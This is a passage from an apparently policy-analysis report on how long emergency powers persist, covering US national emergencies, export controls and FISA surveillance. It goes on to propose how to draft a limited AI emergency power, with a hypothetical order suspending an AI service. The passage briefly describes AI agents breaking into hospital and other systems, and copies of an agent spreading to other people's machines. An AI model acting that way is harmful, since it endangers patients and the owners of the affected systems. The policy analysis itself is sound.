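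Lührmann and Rooney's comparison of 60 democracies avoids this mistake, but at least three other things could explain the same correlation. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency. A coup attempt or insurgency can both damage a democracy directly and lead the government to declare an emergency. If a government bans demonstrations for a month, a democracy index that includes freedom of assembly may fall for that reason alone, even if the freedom soon returns.

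Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse.

Comparing types of crisis can partly test whether declaring an emergency itself damages democracy. Politicians don't cause earthquakes, so an emergency declared after one is less likely to reflect a plan the government already had. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, which covers consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, found no association between natural disasters and democratic decline, but did find one for emergencies that governments declared over domestic man-made events. If declaring an emergency were enough to damage a democracy, there should probably be some decline after natural disasters too.

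This doesn't show that emergency powers are harmless. Disaster emergencies may be less harmful because they are shorter, cover a smaller area or give officials less control over political opponents. In Peltz's analysis, an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government and well-designed emergency provisions each made abuse less likely, which suggests that institutions matter as well as the original crisis.

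An AI emergency would probably be more like the man-made cases. People would disagree about who was responsible and how serious the danger was, and the government's critics might include the companies or researchers it wanted to restrict. The reassuring results for floods and earthquakes therefore don't easily apply to it.

### The number and ages of American emergencies

The United States has unusually good records on the length of declarations. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Presidents had renewed 44 of them during the previous year and had declared another three less than a year earlier, which makes 47 in force on that date. Their ages were:

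| Age on 24 June 2026 | Emergencies in force |
| --- | --- |
| Under 5 years | 13 |
| 5 to 10 years | 10 |
| 10 to 20 years | 12 |
| Over 20 years | 12 |

Other counts can differ slightly because some orders build on an earlier emergency and others declare a new one. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives 48 in its title.

The oldest emergency began on 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis. The median one, which President Obama declared over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, was 11 years old. President Biden amended it in his 2023 executive order on AI, which sought to make American cloud companies report foreign customers training powerful models. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025 but renewed the cyber emergency, most recently in March 2026. A president could therefore attach at least some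 AI measures to an existing emergency without declaring one over AI.

Congress had intended a different result. According to Little's history of the subject, a Senate committee found in 1973 that four outdated emergencies were still in effect, including one from President Roosevelt's response to the banking crisis of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and introduced the yearly renewal.

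In practice, renewal takes little more than a short notice. In September 2026, President Trump again renewed the emergency declared over the September 2001 attacks, on the ground that "the terrorist threat continues", according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Truthout reports that earlier investigations found no evidence that Congress had done this properly.

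The same article quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the sanctions order that accompanied the 2001 emergency. In her account, nobody decided to make the system permanent, but "it became permanent anyway" because letting it lapse was unthinkable and reopening the question was awkward. Officials later used the sanctions powers for problems their drafters hadn't had in mind, including Venezuela and fentanyl.

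Some declarations have continued even after presidents removed much of their original content. In 2014 President Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency that had protected Iraqi funds and property, but left the emergency in place. President Trump renewed it in May 2026. In 2018 the president renewed one of the Iran emergencies two months late, even though it had technically lapsed by then, according to the Brennan Center.

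Sanctions are an innocent explanation for much of this. Under IEEPA, a president needs a declared emergency to freeze foreign assets, and most of the 47 emergencies support sanctions of some kind. A president who wants to keep sanctions on a government for 20 years has to keep declaring an emergency. The long list is mostly evidence that presidents use emergency law as an ordinary tool of foreign policy. It is weaker evidence of how long a president would keep emergency controls on American companies or citizens.

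### Export controls and communications equipment

Export controls are the closest of these histories to AI policy. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government restrict exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit*, Barry (2026) traces much of the act to a 1976 report by a task force led by J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments. Bucy's group wanted the government to control militarily critical technologies instead of concentrating on finished products. Barry sees the same approach in today's controls on chips for China.

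Congress gave the Act an expiry date and repeatedly failed to agree on an extension in time. Each time, the president declared an emergency under IEEPA and ordered the existing controls to continue. The dates in the Brennan Center's list show the gaps getting longer:

| President declared the emergency | President ended it | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 October 1983 | 20 December 1983 | 2 months |
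| 30 March 1984 | 12 July 1985 | 15 months |
| 30 September 1990 | 30 September 1993 | 3 years |
| 30 June 1994 (with a replacement order that August) | 4 April 2001 | Almost 7 years |
| 17 August 2001 | Still in force in June 2026 | Almost 25 years |

In the last of these declarations, President George W. Bush found that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology, now that the Act had expired, was a threat. Congress's failure to renew a law had in effect become part of the emergency. The controls continued with at most a brief interruption, but they now rested on an emergency that the president could renew alone rather than on a statute that Congress had debated.

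Congress finally passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in August 2018. This Act was the legal basis for the 18-day controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The old emergency continued after the Act passed, but with a much smaller role, because the Act left some sanctions over missiles and chemical and biological weapons to be enforced through IEEPA.

Few members of Congress wanted the United States to have no controls on military technology, and the danger that such technology would reach hostile governments hadn't passed, so it would be unfair to call the whole history an abuse. But members disagreed about the details of a new law, and the emergency let them postpone a decision for 17 years. That is a reason to be careful with expiry dates, since a date forces a decision only if officials can't get the same power elsewhere.

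President Trump declared the more recent emergency, over communications equipment, in May 2019 because of the risk that foreign adversaries would exploit vulnerabilities in American communications networks. His order allows the Commerce Department to prohibit or set conditions on transactions involving technology from those adversaries. Many people at the time associated the order with the Chinese company Huawei, but it didn't name a company.

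President Trump relied on the emergency declaration in August 2020 for his orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, and in January 2021 for an order against other Chinese software. President Biden revoked those orders in June 2021, but he kept the emergency in place and told officials to assess such apps by a set of criteria. The Commerce Department set up an office to do this work. In June 2024, five years after the declaration, the department issued its first ban on a particular company's products, those of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. In January 2025 it completed a rule against certain Chinese and Russian technology in cars.

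President Trump renewed the emergency in May 2026. By then it supported a staff, rules, and decisions that companies had already made about their suppliers. The danger may be real and some of the rules may be sensible, but it is hard to justify the power as too urgent for Congress when it took five years to produce its first company ban.

A government can also let an emergency lapse and later declare a new one on the same subject. President Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid in May 2020. President Biden suspended the order for 90 days in January 2021, and nobody renewed the emergency. In August 2026, the White House announced a new one. A register would show two emergencies with a gap of several years, which is accurate for the legal power but could mislead someone measuring how long the government had worried about the grid.

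### Surveillance under sections 215 and 702

The two surveillance cases concern statutes that would expire unless Congress voted to renew them. Section 215 of the Patriot Act covered business records, and the National Security Agency used it to justify collecting phone records in bulk. Congress first set it to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it several times, sometimes for years and sometimes for a few weeks.

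The agency began the bulk collection in 2001 on the president's own authority and moved it under section 215 in 2006. Anyone who tracked only the statute would have dated the start of the programme about five years too late. After Edward Snowden exposed it, Congress let the section lapse for a day in June 2015, then restored it with a ban on bulk collection. Phone companies would keep the records, and the agency could ask for those connected to a particular suspect.

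The agency gave up this narrower programme in 2019, after technical problems led it to collect records it had no right to. The government's privacy oversight board found that the programme cost $100 million and led to only one significant investigation. Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020 when the House and Senate couldn't agree on a renewal. It still applied to investigations that had begun earlier, and older, narrower powers to obtain certain business records remained. Even so, a power that Congress had renewed for more than 14 years ended, probably in part because the agency no longer wanted its most controversial use.

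Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been much more useful to the intelligence agencies. Congress passed it in 2008 to give a legal basis to surveillance that had also begun on the president's authority after September 2001. It lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those Americans' messages. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

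Renewal of Section 702 failed in 2026. In April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend it until April 2029, with criminal penalties for officials who knowingly broke the rules on searches. On 5 June the Senate declined, by 52 votes to 47, to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House rejected a short extension on 11 June, and the section lapsed the next day. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) attributes that extension's failure to opposition from both parties.

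The surveillance continued despite the lapse. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the collection in year-long certifications, and that the law allows each one to run until its own end date. The court had issued the latest one in March 2026, so the agencies could keep collecting until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone, the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, later testified that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a renewal soon, because companies might stop cooperating.

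By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill. Advocates of reform object that doing so would prevent a separate vote on requiring a warrant before officials search for Americans' messages. Congress also lacks a public account of how well the current rules work. The court's March ruling reportedly found that some of the FBI's search filters let analysts access Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law requires. The government was due to release the ruling or a summary by 13 September but had published neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

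The lapse has so far affected the politics more than the surveillance. It gave opponents of the current rules some bargaining power, because supporters now need a new law before March. At least until the certification runs out, it would be wrong to count section 702 either as a power that Congress ended or as one that nothing can end.

### Measures that did end

These cases are famous partly because they lasted. Someone writing about persistence will naturally look at current emergencies, and long emergencies are far more likely than short ones to still be in force.

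An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a country declares ten emergencies every year, of which nine last a month and one lasts 20 years. After 20 years, 20 long emergencies will be in force and, on average, fewer than one short one. About 96% of the emergencies in force will be long, even though 90% of those the country declared lasted only a month.

The solution is to follow every measure adopted in some period, including those that ended quickly. The American list allows this for declarations. It has 56 from before 2016, of which 24 were still in force in June 2026 and another ten had ended after a decade or more. So 34 of the 56, or 61%, lasted at least ten years. At least five of the other 22 ended because a president replaced them with another emergency on the same subject or moved their contents into one.

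Correcting for the selection problem therefore doesn't make American emergencies look short. But the result applies mainly to sanctions, which make up most of the list. Several of the domestic emergencies on it ended much sooner. President Bush suspended wage rules for federal construction contracts after Hurricane Katrina in September 2005 and restored them eight weeks later. President Obama declared an emergency over swine flu in October 2009, and nobody renewed it.

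Researchers also have to account for measures that haven't ended yet. Leaving them out, or treating today as their last day, would make measures look shorter than they are. A standard solution is to calculate, for each year of age, the share of measures reaching that age that lasted at least another year. Multiplying the shares for the first ten years, for example, gives the chance that a measure lasts ten years. A measure that is now six years old counts in the first six calculations and then drops out, so researchers don't have to guess when it will end.

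COVID-19 provides the largest recent group of emergencies to follow. *Pandemic Backsliding*, an early brief from the democracy research institute V-Dem, put 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic. It opened with Hungary, where parliament had just let Prime Minister Orbán rule by decree indefinitely.

Hungary was unusual in keeping emergency rule for years. By 2023, almost every government had ended its stay-at-home orders, business closures and travel bans. Spain ended its nationwide state of alarm in May 2021, and Italy ended its state of emergency in March 2022. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act were gone by the time the Act reached its two-year limit in March 2022. In the United States, a joint resolution of Congress ended the national emergency in April 2023, just over three years after it began.

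Some pandemic measures did stay. Britain made remote court hearings a permanent option, which many people would consider an improvement. The American legal shield for makers of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments runs until the end of 2029. The officials who ended the lockdowns had little reason to remove rules that helped courts or companies and that most of the public never noticed.

Other temporary restrictions ended too. Canada invoked its Emergencies Act against trucker protests on 14 February 2022 and revoked the emergency nine days later. The United States lifted its 2014 pause on funding for certain dangerous virus research after three years. These examples show that governments sometimes give emergency powers back, but not how often, and there is no comprehensive register of powers and practices across countries.

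### What long-lived measures have in common

The measures that last longest are mostly ones that a single official can renew with little effort. A president can extend a declared emergency past its one-year limit with a notice of a few paragraphs, and most of the American emergencies declared before 2016 lasted at least ten years. Congress, by contrast, had to vote to renew sections 215 and 702, and both eventually lapsed. The effort that renewal takes matters more than the formal rule. A drafter can make renewal harder through the wording of the expiry clause.

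How long a measure lasts also depends on whom it burdens. Lockdowns affected nearly everybody, so pressure to end them was constant. Sanctions fall mainly on foreigners, who can't vote in American elections, and people whose messages an agency collects in secret don't know they have anything to complain about. Congress restricted the phone-records programme two years after a leak made it public.

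The type of danger also matters. The public could use hospital admissions to judge roughly whether a lockdown was still needed. With terrorism, weapons proliferation or foreign hacking, officials can always say with some justification that the threat continues, and an absence of attacks may mean either that the danger has gone or that the measure is working.

A measure also becomes harder to remove once agencies and companies organise their work around it. The export-control emergency supported thousands of licensing decisions, and ending it without a replacement would have left exporters and officials with no clear rules. Broad wording also makes a measure harder to remove, because others can use it for new purposes. Officials would have had fewer reasons to renew the 2001 sanctions order if it had covered only those responsible for the September 11 attacks.

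These features often occur together. Most sanctions are easy to renew, target foreigners and concern dangers with no clear end, so we can't tell from the American list which feature matters most. The conclusions also rest on a modest number of cases, mostly from one country.

An AI emergency power could easily have several of the features that help emergency measures last. The danger may have no clear end, officials may keep the evidence secret, and an agency set up to test models would acquire staff and routines. But large AI companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and they would press to remove a measure that cost them money. A measure that mainly restricted foreign customers, independent researchers or smaller competitors would probably last longer, because the large companies would have less reason to oppose it.

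## Writing a power that is limited and ends

Presidents can renew a national emergency with a short notice because the law Congress wrote requires little more. Anyone drafting an emergency power over AI faces similar choices. The five most important are what triggers the power, who must confirm the danger, what officials may then do, how long they may do it, and what happens when that time runs out. A tight rule on any of these makes abuse harder, but it also makes it more likely that officials will lack the authority to stop a real danger.

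Legislators tend to make these choices late. In its October 2026 proposals on AI emergencies, the Cato Institute points out that several states limited their governors' emergency powers only after governors had used them against COVID-19, which made the reforms reactive and needlessly partisan. It wants legislatures to set limits on AI emergency powers before anyone is tempted to abuse them.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) also recommends that governments prepare early, but it deliberately leaves out expanded emergency powers, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, think there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and they think a government needs years to build the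 institutions to deal with it. So they would spend almost without limit on reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, model testing and skilled staff, and hold off on heavy regulation until the need for it is clear.

Testers and good information are useful under any emergency law, since officials who understand a danger can respond to it more narrowly. But Ball's account of the Fable episode suggests that a government without a suitable power may well use an unsuitable one. There is therefore a fairly good case for writing a narrow power in advance, though Winter and Bullock don't go that far. Their colleague Mackenzie Arnold came closer in August 2026, when she called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident, according to LawAI (2026).

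### The trigger

A loosely worded trigger covers dangers the drafter didn't foresee, which is valuable with a technology that changes every few months, but it may also cover things that aren't dangers. Cato would bar governors from using emergency powers without objective, verifiable findings. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a developer's internal warning that no outsider had examined. Cato suggests tying the power to particular kinds of incident, such as an AI system disrupting the electrical grid.

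A drafter could let officials use the power only after an actual attack or after independent testers have reproduced dangerous behaviour, and in both cases also require a finding that serious harm is likely within a stated number of days. Making officials wait for an incident would leave the first victims unprotected, and officials who can act on predictions alone are hard to prove wrong.

A numerical trigger is harder to stretch, but its numbers go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for one of the leading models of the time. They would let an agency update such definitions. That is sensible for ordinary regulation, but an agency that can redefine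 its own emergency trigger during an emergency has no real limit on its power. The drafter could allow updates only before an emergency and after public notice.

A numerical test can also be less reliable than it looks. A sample clause from LawAI, written for a different purpose, would delay a rule on risky models until software could check compliance cheaply. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to find that a tool cost no more than $10,000 per check and had false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. Suppose officials ran a tool that accurate on 1,000 models, of which five were dangerous. It would probably flag all five, along with about ten of the 995 harmless ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. A single alarm would therefore justify investigating a model but would be weak grounds for shutting it down.

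LawAI also concedes that nothing in its clause forces the secretary to make the finding. A reluctant official could put it off for years. With an emergency power, the greater worry is an official too eager to make it. Both problems arise because someone still has to decide whether the facts fit the wording, however precise it is.

Some judges will strike down a trigger that is too loose. Michigan's governor fought COVID-19 partly under a 1945 law that let her issue orders to protect life and property until she declared the emergency over. In *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held the law unconstitutional because it gave her the legislature's power to make laws. The law limited her orders only with the words "reasonable" and "necessary", which the majority thought gave her no real guidance. The three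 dissenters thought the standards were as precise as the subject allowed.

Drafters elsewhere can't count on the same result. Forty-one days later, Kentucky's Supreme Court unanimously upheld its governor's use of emergency powers under nearly identical constitutional provisions, according to *One Virus, Two Results*, a comparison of the two cases. The Michigan majority still offers drafters a useful rule, that standards must become more precise as a power becomes broader and longer-lasting. Under that rule, a power to suspend one service for two weeks can have a somewhat looser trigger than a power to close a whole industry indefinitely.

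### Who must confirm the danger

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, warned in 2004 that definitions alone will not restrain a president during a panic, because he can always find clever lawyers to stretch them. Ackerman argued that definitions work only if somebody outside the executive also has to agree. Cato proposes two such checks. A technical body independent of the company involved would determine whether the danger exists, and the emergency declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.

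The obvious objection is that emergencies require speed. Cato replies that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours. This is true of ratification, which comes later, but doubtful for the technical finding if the governor has to wait for it. Outside experts may need days to get a company's logs and reproduce an attack, and in that time an AI agent could break into many more systems. The drafter can keep the check and avoid most of the delay by letting an official act first and ending the order automatically if the experts don't confirm it within, say, 72 hours.

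The experts also need to be independent of the officials who want the order and of the company's competitors. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of specialists from private companies whom the government could call on in an emergency. This would help with the shortage of expertise, but many of the specialists would presumably have worked for a rival of the company under investigation. It would be safer to appoint a panel in advance, choosing members whom both main parties accept and publishing their interests.

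Since 2021, Kentucky's governor has needed the attorney general's approval to suspend a statute in an emergency, as Louisville Public Media's *KY Supreme Court Hears Arguments Over Laws Limiting Beshear Powers* (2021) describes. The state's Supreme Court upheld this requirement, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch*. Getting a second signature takes only hours. It is a serious check in Kentucky because voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. An attorney general whom the president can dismiss would provide much less protection, while one from the opposing party might refuse for political reasons.

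Ackerman would give opposition members the chair and a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, with immediate access to every document. The committees would decide how much to make public and would brief other legislators before each vote, in secret if necessary. This would suit AI emergencies well, because much of the evidence will be confidential. But it increases the risk of leaks, which could be serious if the evidence includes a working cyberattack.

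### What officials may do

Cato wants legislatures to list the powers available in an AI incident and to leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated statutes. A list causes no delay when it contains the right tool. When it doesn't, officials have to wait for new legislation or stretch an old law, so the objection about speed has some merit here. For example, if the list mentions only developers, officials may be unable to order a cloud company to disconnect a dangerous agent that somebody else is running.

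The drafter can deal with much of this by applying the power to everyone who runs the system while keeping the permitted action narrow. A power to block the release of new models would also be too narrow, because it would not cover the use of models before release. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and had not sold them to anybody.

Pennsylvania's constitution requires the legislature to write separate rules for each type of disaster, and the text published by 50 Constitutions lists "technological disaster" as one type. Legislators could use this requirement to set narrower powers for AI incidents than for floods.

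An emergency law should exclude some powers, however useful they seem. Ackerman would forbid censorship in an emergency, partly to protect free speech and partly to keep votes on extensions fair. If the government can censor its opponents, they have a reason to vote against even a justified extension, just to end the censorship.

Ohio's legislature can also cancel one order and leave the rest of an emergency in place. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 107.43*, officials may not reissue a cancelled order, or a similar one, for 60 days. In October 2025 the governor declared an emergency over intoxicating hemp, a consumer product, and a representative introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. C. R. No. 28* to rescind part of his order. An order suspending an AI service would be more like the hemp order than like a lockdown. A legislature might want to lift the suspension for hospitals,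 for example, while keeping it for everybody else.

### How long the power lasts

A short limit forces officials to justify themselves while people still remember the original reason. A long one gives them time to find out what happened, and spares the legislature from voting on incomplete evidence. After COVID-19, four states settled on quite different limits:

| State | Limit without the legislature | Other limits on the governor |
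| --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania | 21 days | No new declaration on substantially similar facts unless the legislature approves |
| Michigan | 28 days, under a 1976 law | The 1945 law without a time limit is gone; legislators repealed it after the court's ruling |
| Kentucky | 30 days for the governor's orders | The attorney general must approve the suspension of a statute |
| Ohio | 90 days, then extensions of up to 60 days | The legislature can end an emergency after 30 days |

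What happens if the legislature does nothing matters at least as much as the number of days the power lasts. In Arkansas, emergency orders continue unless a legislative council votes to stop them, according to NCSL's *Legislative Oversight of Emergency Executive Powers*, a survey of state laws. In Pennsylvania, they lapse unless the legislature votes to continue them. Delay and absent members therefore help a governor who wants to keep a power in Arkansas, while in Pennsylvania delay works against him.

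The 1976 Act originally let both houses of Congress end a national emergency by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress can't change people's legal rights without sending the measure to the president, who may veto it. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both houses. If every seat is filled and every member votes, that is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators.

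In 2019, both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed.

Pennsylvania had a similar problem until voters changed the constitution. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the governor could veto a resolution ending his own emergency declaration, and he vetoed one, as Spotlight PA (2021) reported. In May 2021 voters approved an amendment that removed the veto, according to JURIST's *Pennsylvania becomes first state to limit governor’s authority under emergency disaster declaration* (2021). By 10 June, a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency was before the Pennsylvania Senate.

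Congress can't remove the president's veto without a constitutional amendment, but it can write an expiry date into the statute. The power then ends without a new bill for the president to veto, and continues only if Congress passes an extension. Under the Cato Institute's proposal for the National Emergencies Act, a new emergency would expire after about 20 days unless Congress approved it by joint resolution, and Congress would have to approve each yearly renewal.

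Even so, a government with a loyal majority could renew an emergency forever. Ackerman's answer is to make each renewal harder than the last. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, each extension would last two months and need a larger share of the votes:

| Stage | Share needed | Votes in a 435-seat chamber | Votes in a 100-seat chamber | Votes that can block it |
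| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First two or three months | Over 50% | 218 | 51 | 218 or 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 60 | 175 or 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 70 | 131 or 31 |
| Each two months after that | 80% | 348 | 80 | 88 or 21 |

These figures treat each percentage as a share of all the seats. After roughly six or seven months, about a fifth of either chamber could end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to restrain the executive from the start, because the executive will later need votes from legislators it might otherwise ignore. Legislators who fear looking weak after an attack could vote for the first extension and against a later one. Ackerman would also keep the threshold high after an emergency ended and lower it in the same steps, so that a government couldn't start a new one the next day with a bare majority.

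South Africa's constitution contains a simpler version, which requires 60% approval for later extensions. One weakness is that a single party may hold enough seats to meet the threshold alone. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency without any opposition votes. In a closely divided country, however, a hostile minority can end a measure that is still necessary, or demand something unrelated in exchange for its support.

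*The anti-emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Patrick Gudridge's reply to Ackerman, objects to the very idea of periods when leaders may act outside the normal constitutional order to save the nation. Ackerman had anticipated a related worry, that officials with elaborate emergency procedures will use them for middling crises. He accepts that risk because he thinks that without them, frequent attacks would turn emergency measures into ordinary law.

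Rising thresholds are awkward for AI because the danger may not fade. If a model can shut down a hospital after seven months as easily as it could on the first day, the case for suspending it hasn't weakened, yet extending the suspension now needs 80% support. By then, however, legislators will have had time to pass an ordinary law with a proper hearing and right of appeal, and the thresholds are best seen as pressure to do so. South Africa's thresholds are in its constitution, but if they were put in an American statute, a later Congress could repeal them by a simple majority.

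Ackerman rejects an absolute time limit like Poland's, which allows a 90-day emergency and one 60-day extension. He thinks a legal deadline that fell during a continuing attack would invite officials to break the law. That worry is weaker for an order against one AI service, since ordinary criminal and regulatory law would still apply after the order ended.

### What happens when the time runs out

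Expiry clauses fail in several ways, and each calls for different wording. The simplest failure is routine renewal. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948. Its parliament, the Knesset, can renew it for up to a year at a time, and *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, describes how renewal has become routine. As Cato suggests, requiring fresh evidence for each vote would help, although a determined majority can approve thin evidence.

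Counter-terrorism laws provide some of the longest experience with expiry clauses. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974. The Act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed or replaced it until permanent legislation took over in 2001. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Australia's record is a little more encouraging. In 2003 its parliament gave the domestic intelligence agency a three-year power to detain people for questioning. The agency never detained anybody under this power, but parliament extended it several times before abolishing it in 2020. The agency kept a power to question people.

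An expiry clause therefore guarantees that the question of renewal comes back, but legislators may decide it without much thought, especially if leaders attach the renewal to a must-pass bill. In November 2019, Congress extended section 215 of the Patriot Act for three months inside a law that kept the government funded. A statute can call for a separate vote, and legislative rules can make it harder to avoid one, but a later majority can change both.

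Officials can also declare the same emergency again. Michigan's legislature refused to extend the COVID-19 emergency beyond 30 April 2020. That day the governor ended the emergency under the 1976 law and declared it again. The Michigan Supreme Court held unanimously that she couldn't use that law to avoid the legislature's limit, but its ruling came five months later. Ohio has tried to prevent such repeat declarations by statute. Under *Section 107.42* of the Ohio Revised Code, a substantially similar declaration does not restart the 90 days. Bethel and Hoskins, in the legislature's official analysis, add that the governor must wait 60 days before declaring an ended emergency again, unless lawmakers approve. The words "substantially similar" will cause disputes, but without them a governor might be able to restart the 90 days by changing the declaration's title.

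A different authority may also impose the same restriction. While Kentucky was limiting its governor's orders to 30 days, the state school board required masks in public schools under a regulation that lasted 270 days. The new limit didn't apply to that regulation, according to the Hoptown Chronicle's *Ky. Supreme Court tells lower court to dissolve injunction*. In Michigan, the health department reimposed many of the governor's restrictions under a public health law three days after the court's ruling. Both decisions may have been good for public health, but a drafter who limits one official has to check whether others can impose the same restrictions.

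The effects of a power can continue after it expires. For example, section 702 surveillance is continuing under a court certification after the law lapsed. An AI order could likewise leave officials with a company's test results, its users' records or a copy of the model. The drafter needs to say what happens to each of these, and whether instructions to other companies end on the same day as the order.

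Abrupt endings cause trouble too. The Michigan Supreme Court refused to suspend the effect of its ruling, even though the pandemic was still going on. A statute can give people a short, fixed period to adjust, as long as officials can't extend it.

### A model order suspending an AI service

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that handles bookings and paperwork, and the agent begins to break into hospital computers. Congress has already passed a law that allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to suspend a dangerous service. The case and all its numbers are invented, and a drafter could reasonably choose others. The order might contain these terms:

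| Part of the order | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | In the past 30 days the named service has broken into critical systems, or independent testers have reproduced such an attack; further serious harm is likely within 14 days; and neither the company nor ordinary law can prevent it in time |
| Exclusions | The secretary may not rely on the service's political statements or its refusal to do something for the government |
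| Confirmation | Two members of a standing three-person technical panel must agree in writing within 72 hours, or the order lapses |
| Permitted actions | Stopping anyone from running the named version with access to outside networks, including in internal tests; requiring the company to preserve its logs |
| Forbidden actions | Taking the model, changing its answers, restricting other services, forbidding anyone to publish |
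| Duration | 14 days, then 30 days for each extension |
| Votes of all members | 218 and 51 for the first extension; 261 and 60 for the second; 305 and 70 for the third; 348 and 80 after that |

The company may go to court from the first hour. It may keep working on the model inside a sealed system, because a ban on running the model at all would prevent repairs. Customers can still retrieve their records, which matters to a clinic that keeps all its appointments in the service.

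Within 24 hours, the secretary gives the evidence to congressional leaders of both parties and to a committee with an opposition chair. Within 72 hours, she publishes the name of the service, the type of harm and the panel's decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Five days before any vote, she reports how many attacks occurred before and after the order, how the suspension has harmed users, how the repair is going and whether any panel member disagrees.

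On day 2 the panel confirms the danger by two votes to one. On day 12 the House votes 251 to 170 and the Senate 57 to 41 to extend the order, so it can run until day 44. Each extension is a joint resolution, which the president signs. The law has to guarantee a vote by a set day, since otherwise 41 senators could let the order expire by prolonging the debate.

By day 35 the company has offered a repair, and the panel can no longer reproduce the attack in most of its tests. The secretary wants another 30 days to be certain. This time the House votes 249 to 180 in favour, which is a majority but 12 votes short of the required 261. The order ends on day 44. If the panel had found earlier that the trigger no longer applied, the secretary would have had to lift the order within 24 hours.

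The wind-down terms then take effect:

- Every instruction to cloud companies and other hosts ends at the same time as the order.
- Officials return or destroy the company's confidential material within 30 days, unless a court lets them keep specific items for a case.
- No federal agency may suspend the service again on substantially similar facts for 60 days unless both houses approve. A new attack counts as a new fact.
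- The secretary publishes a full account within 90 days, and the company can claim compensation if the panel never confirmed the danger.

The House may have been wrong to let the order end. If the repair fails, hospitals will suffer before officials can act again, a risk that comes with any rule a bare majority can't override. Someone who thinks such attacks could kill thousands might prefer a 60% threshold that never rises. A drafter in a country with weak courts might allow only seven days at the start, because two weeks without a service can ruin a small company even if the order later lapses.

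The order would work best against a service that a few companies run on their own computers. It could not recall an open-weight model once people had downloaded its trained parameters, and it would not affect copies of an agent that had already spread to other people's machines. A government facing either problem would need to find and clean the affected systems. Searching private computers to do that would require a separate power with its own limits.

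## Restricting AI research and publication

An order suspending an AI service can't recall a model that people have already downloaded or a method they have read about. Some people therefore want governments to act before anyone trains the model or publishes the method. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty under which countries would ban certain AI research, including publishing and teaching it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

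Governments have tried to restrict dangerous research before, in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology. Controls on money and materials generally worked better than controls on ideas that others could work out for themselves.

### What officials might control

The narrowest restrictions usually cover only a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. Few researchers outside the leading companies have the weights of a closed frontier model, so a rule against exporting them would not affect most research. The same rule applied to open-weight models would affect many academics, who need the weights to study what happens inside a model.

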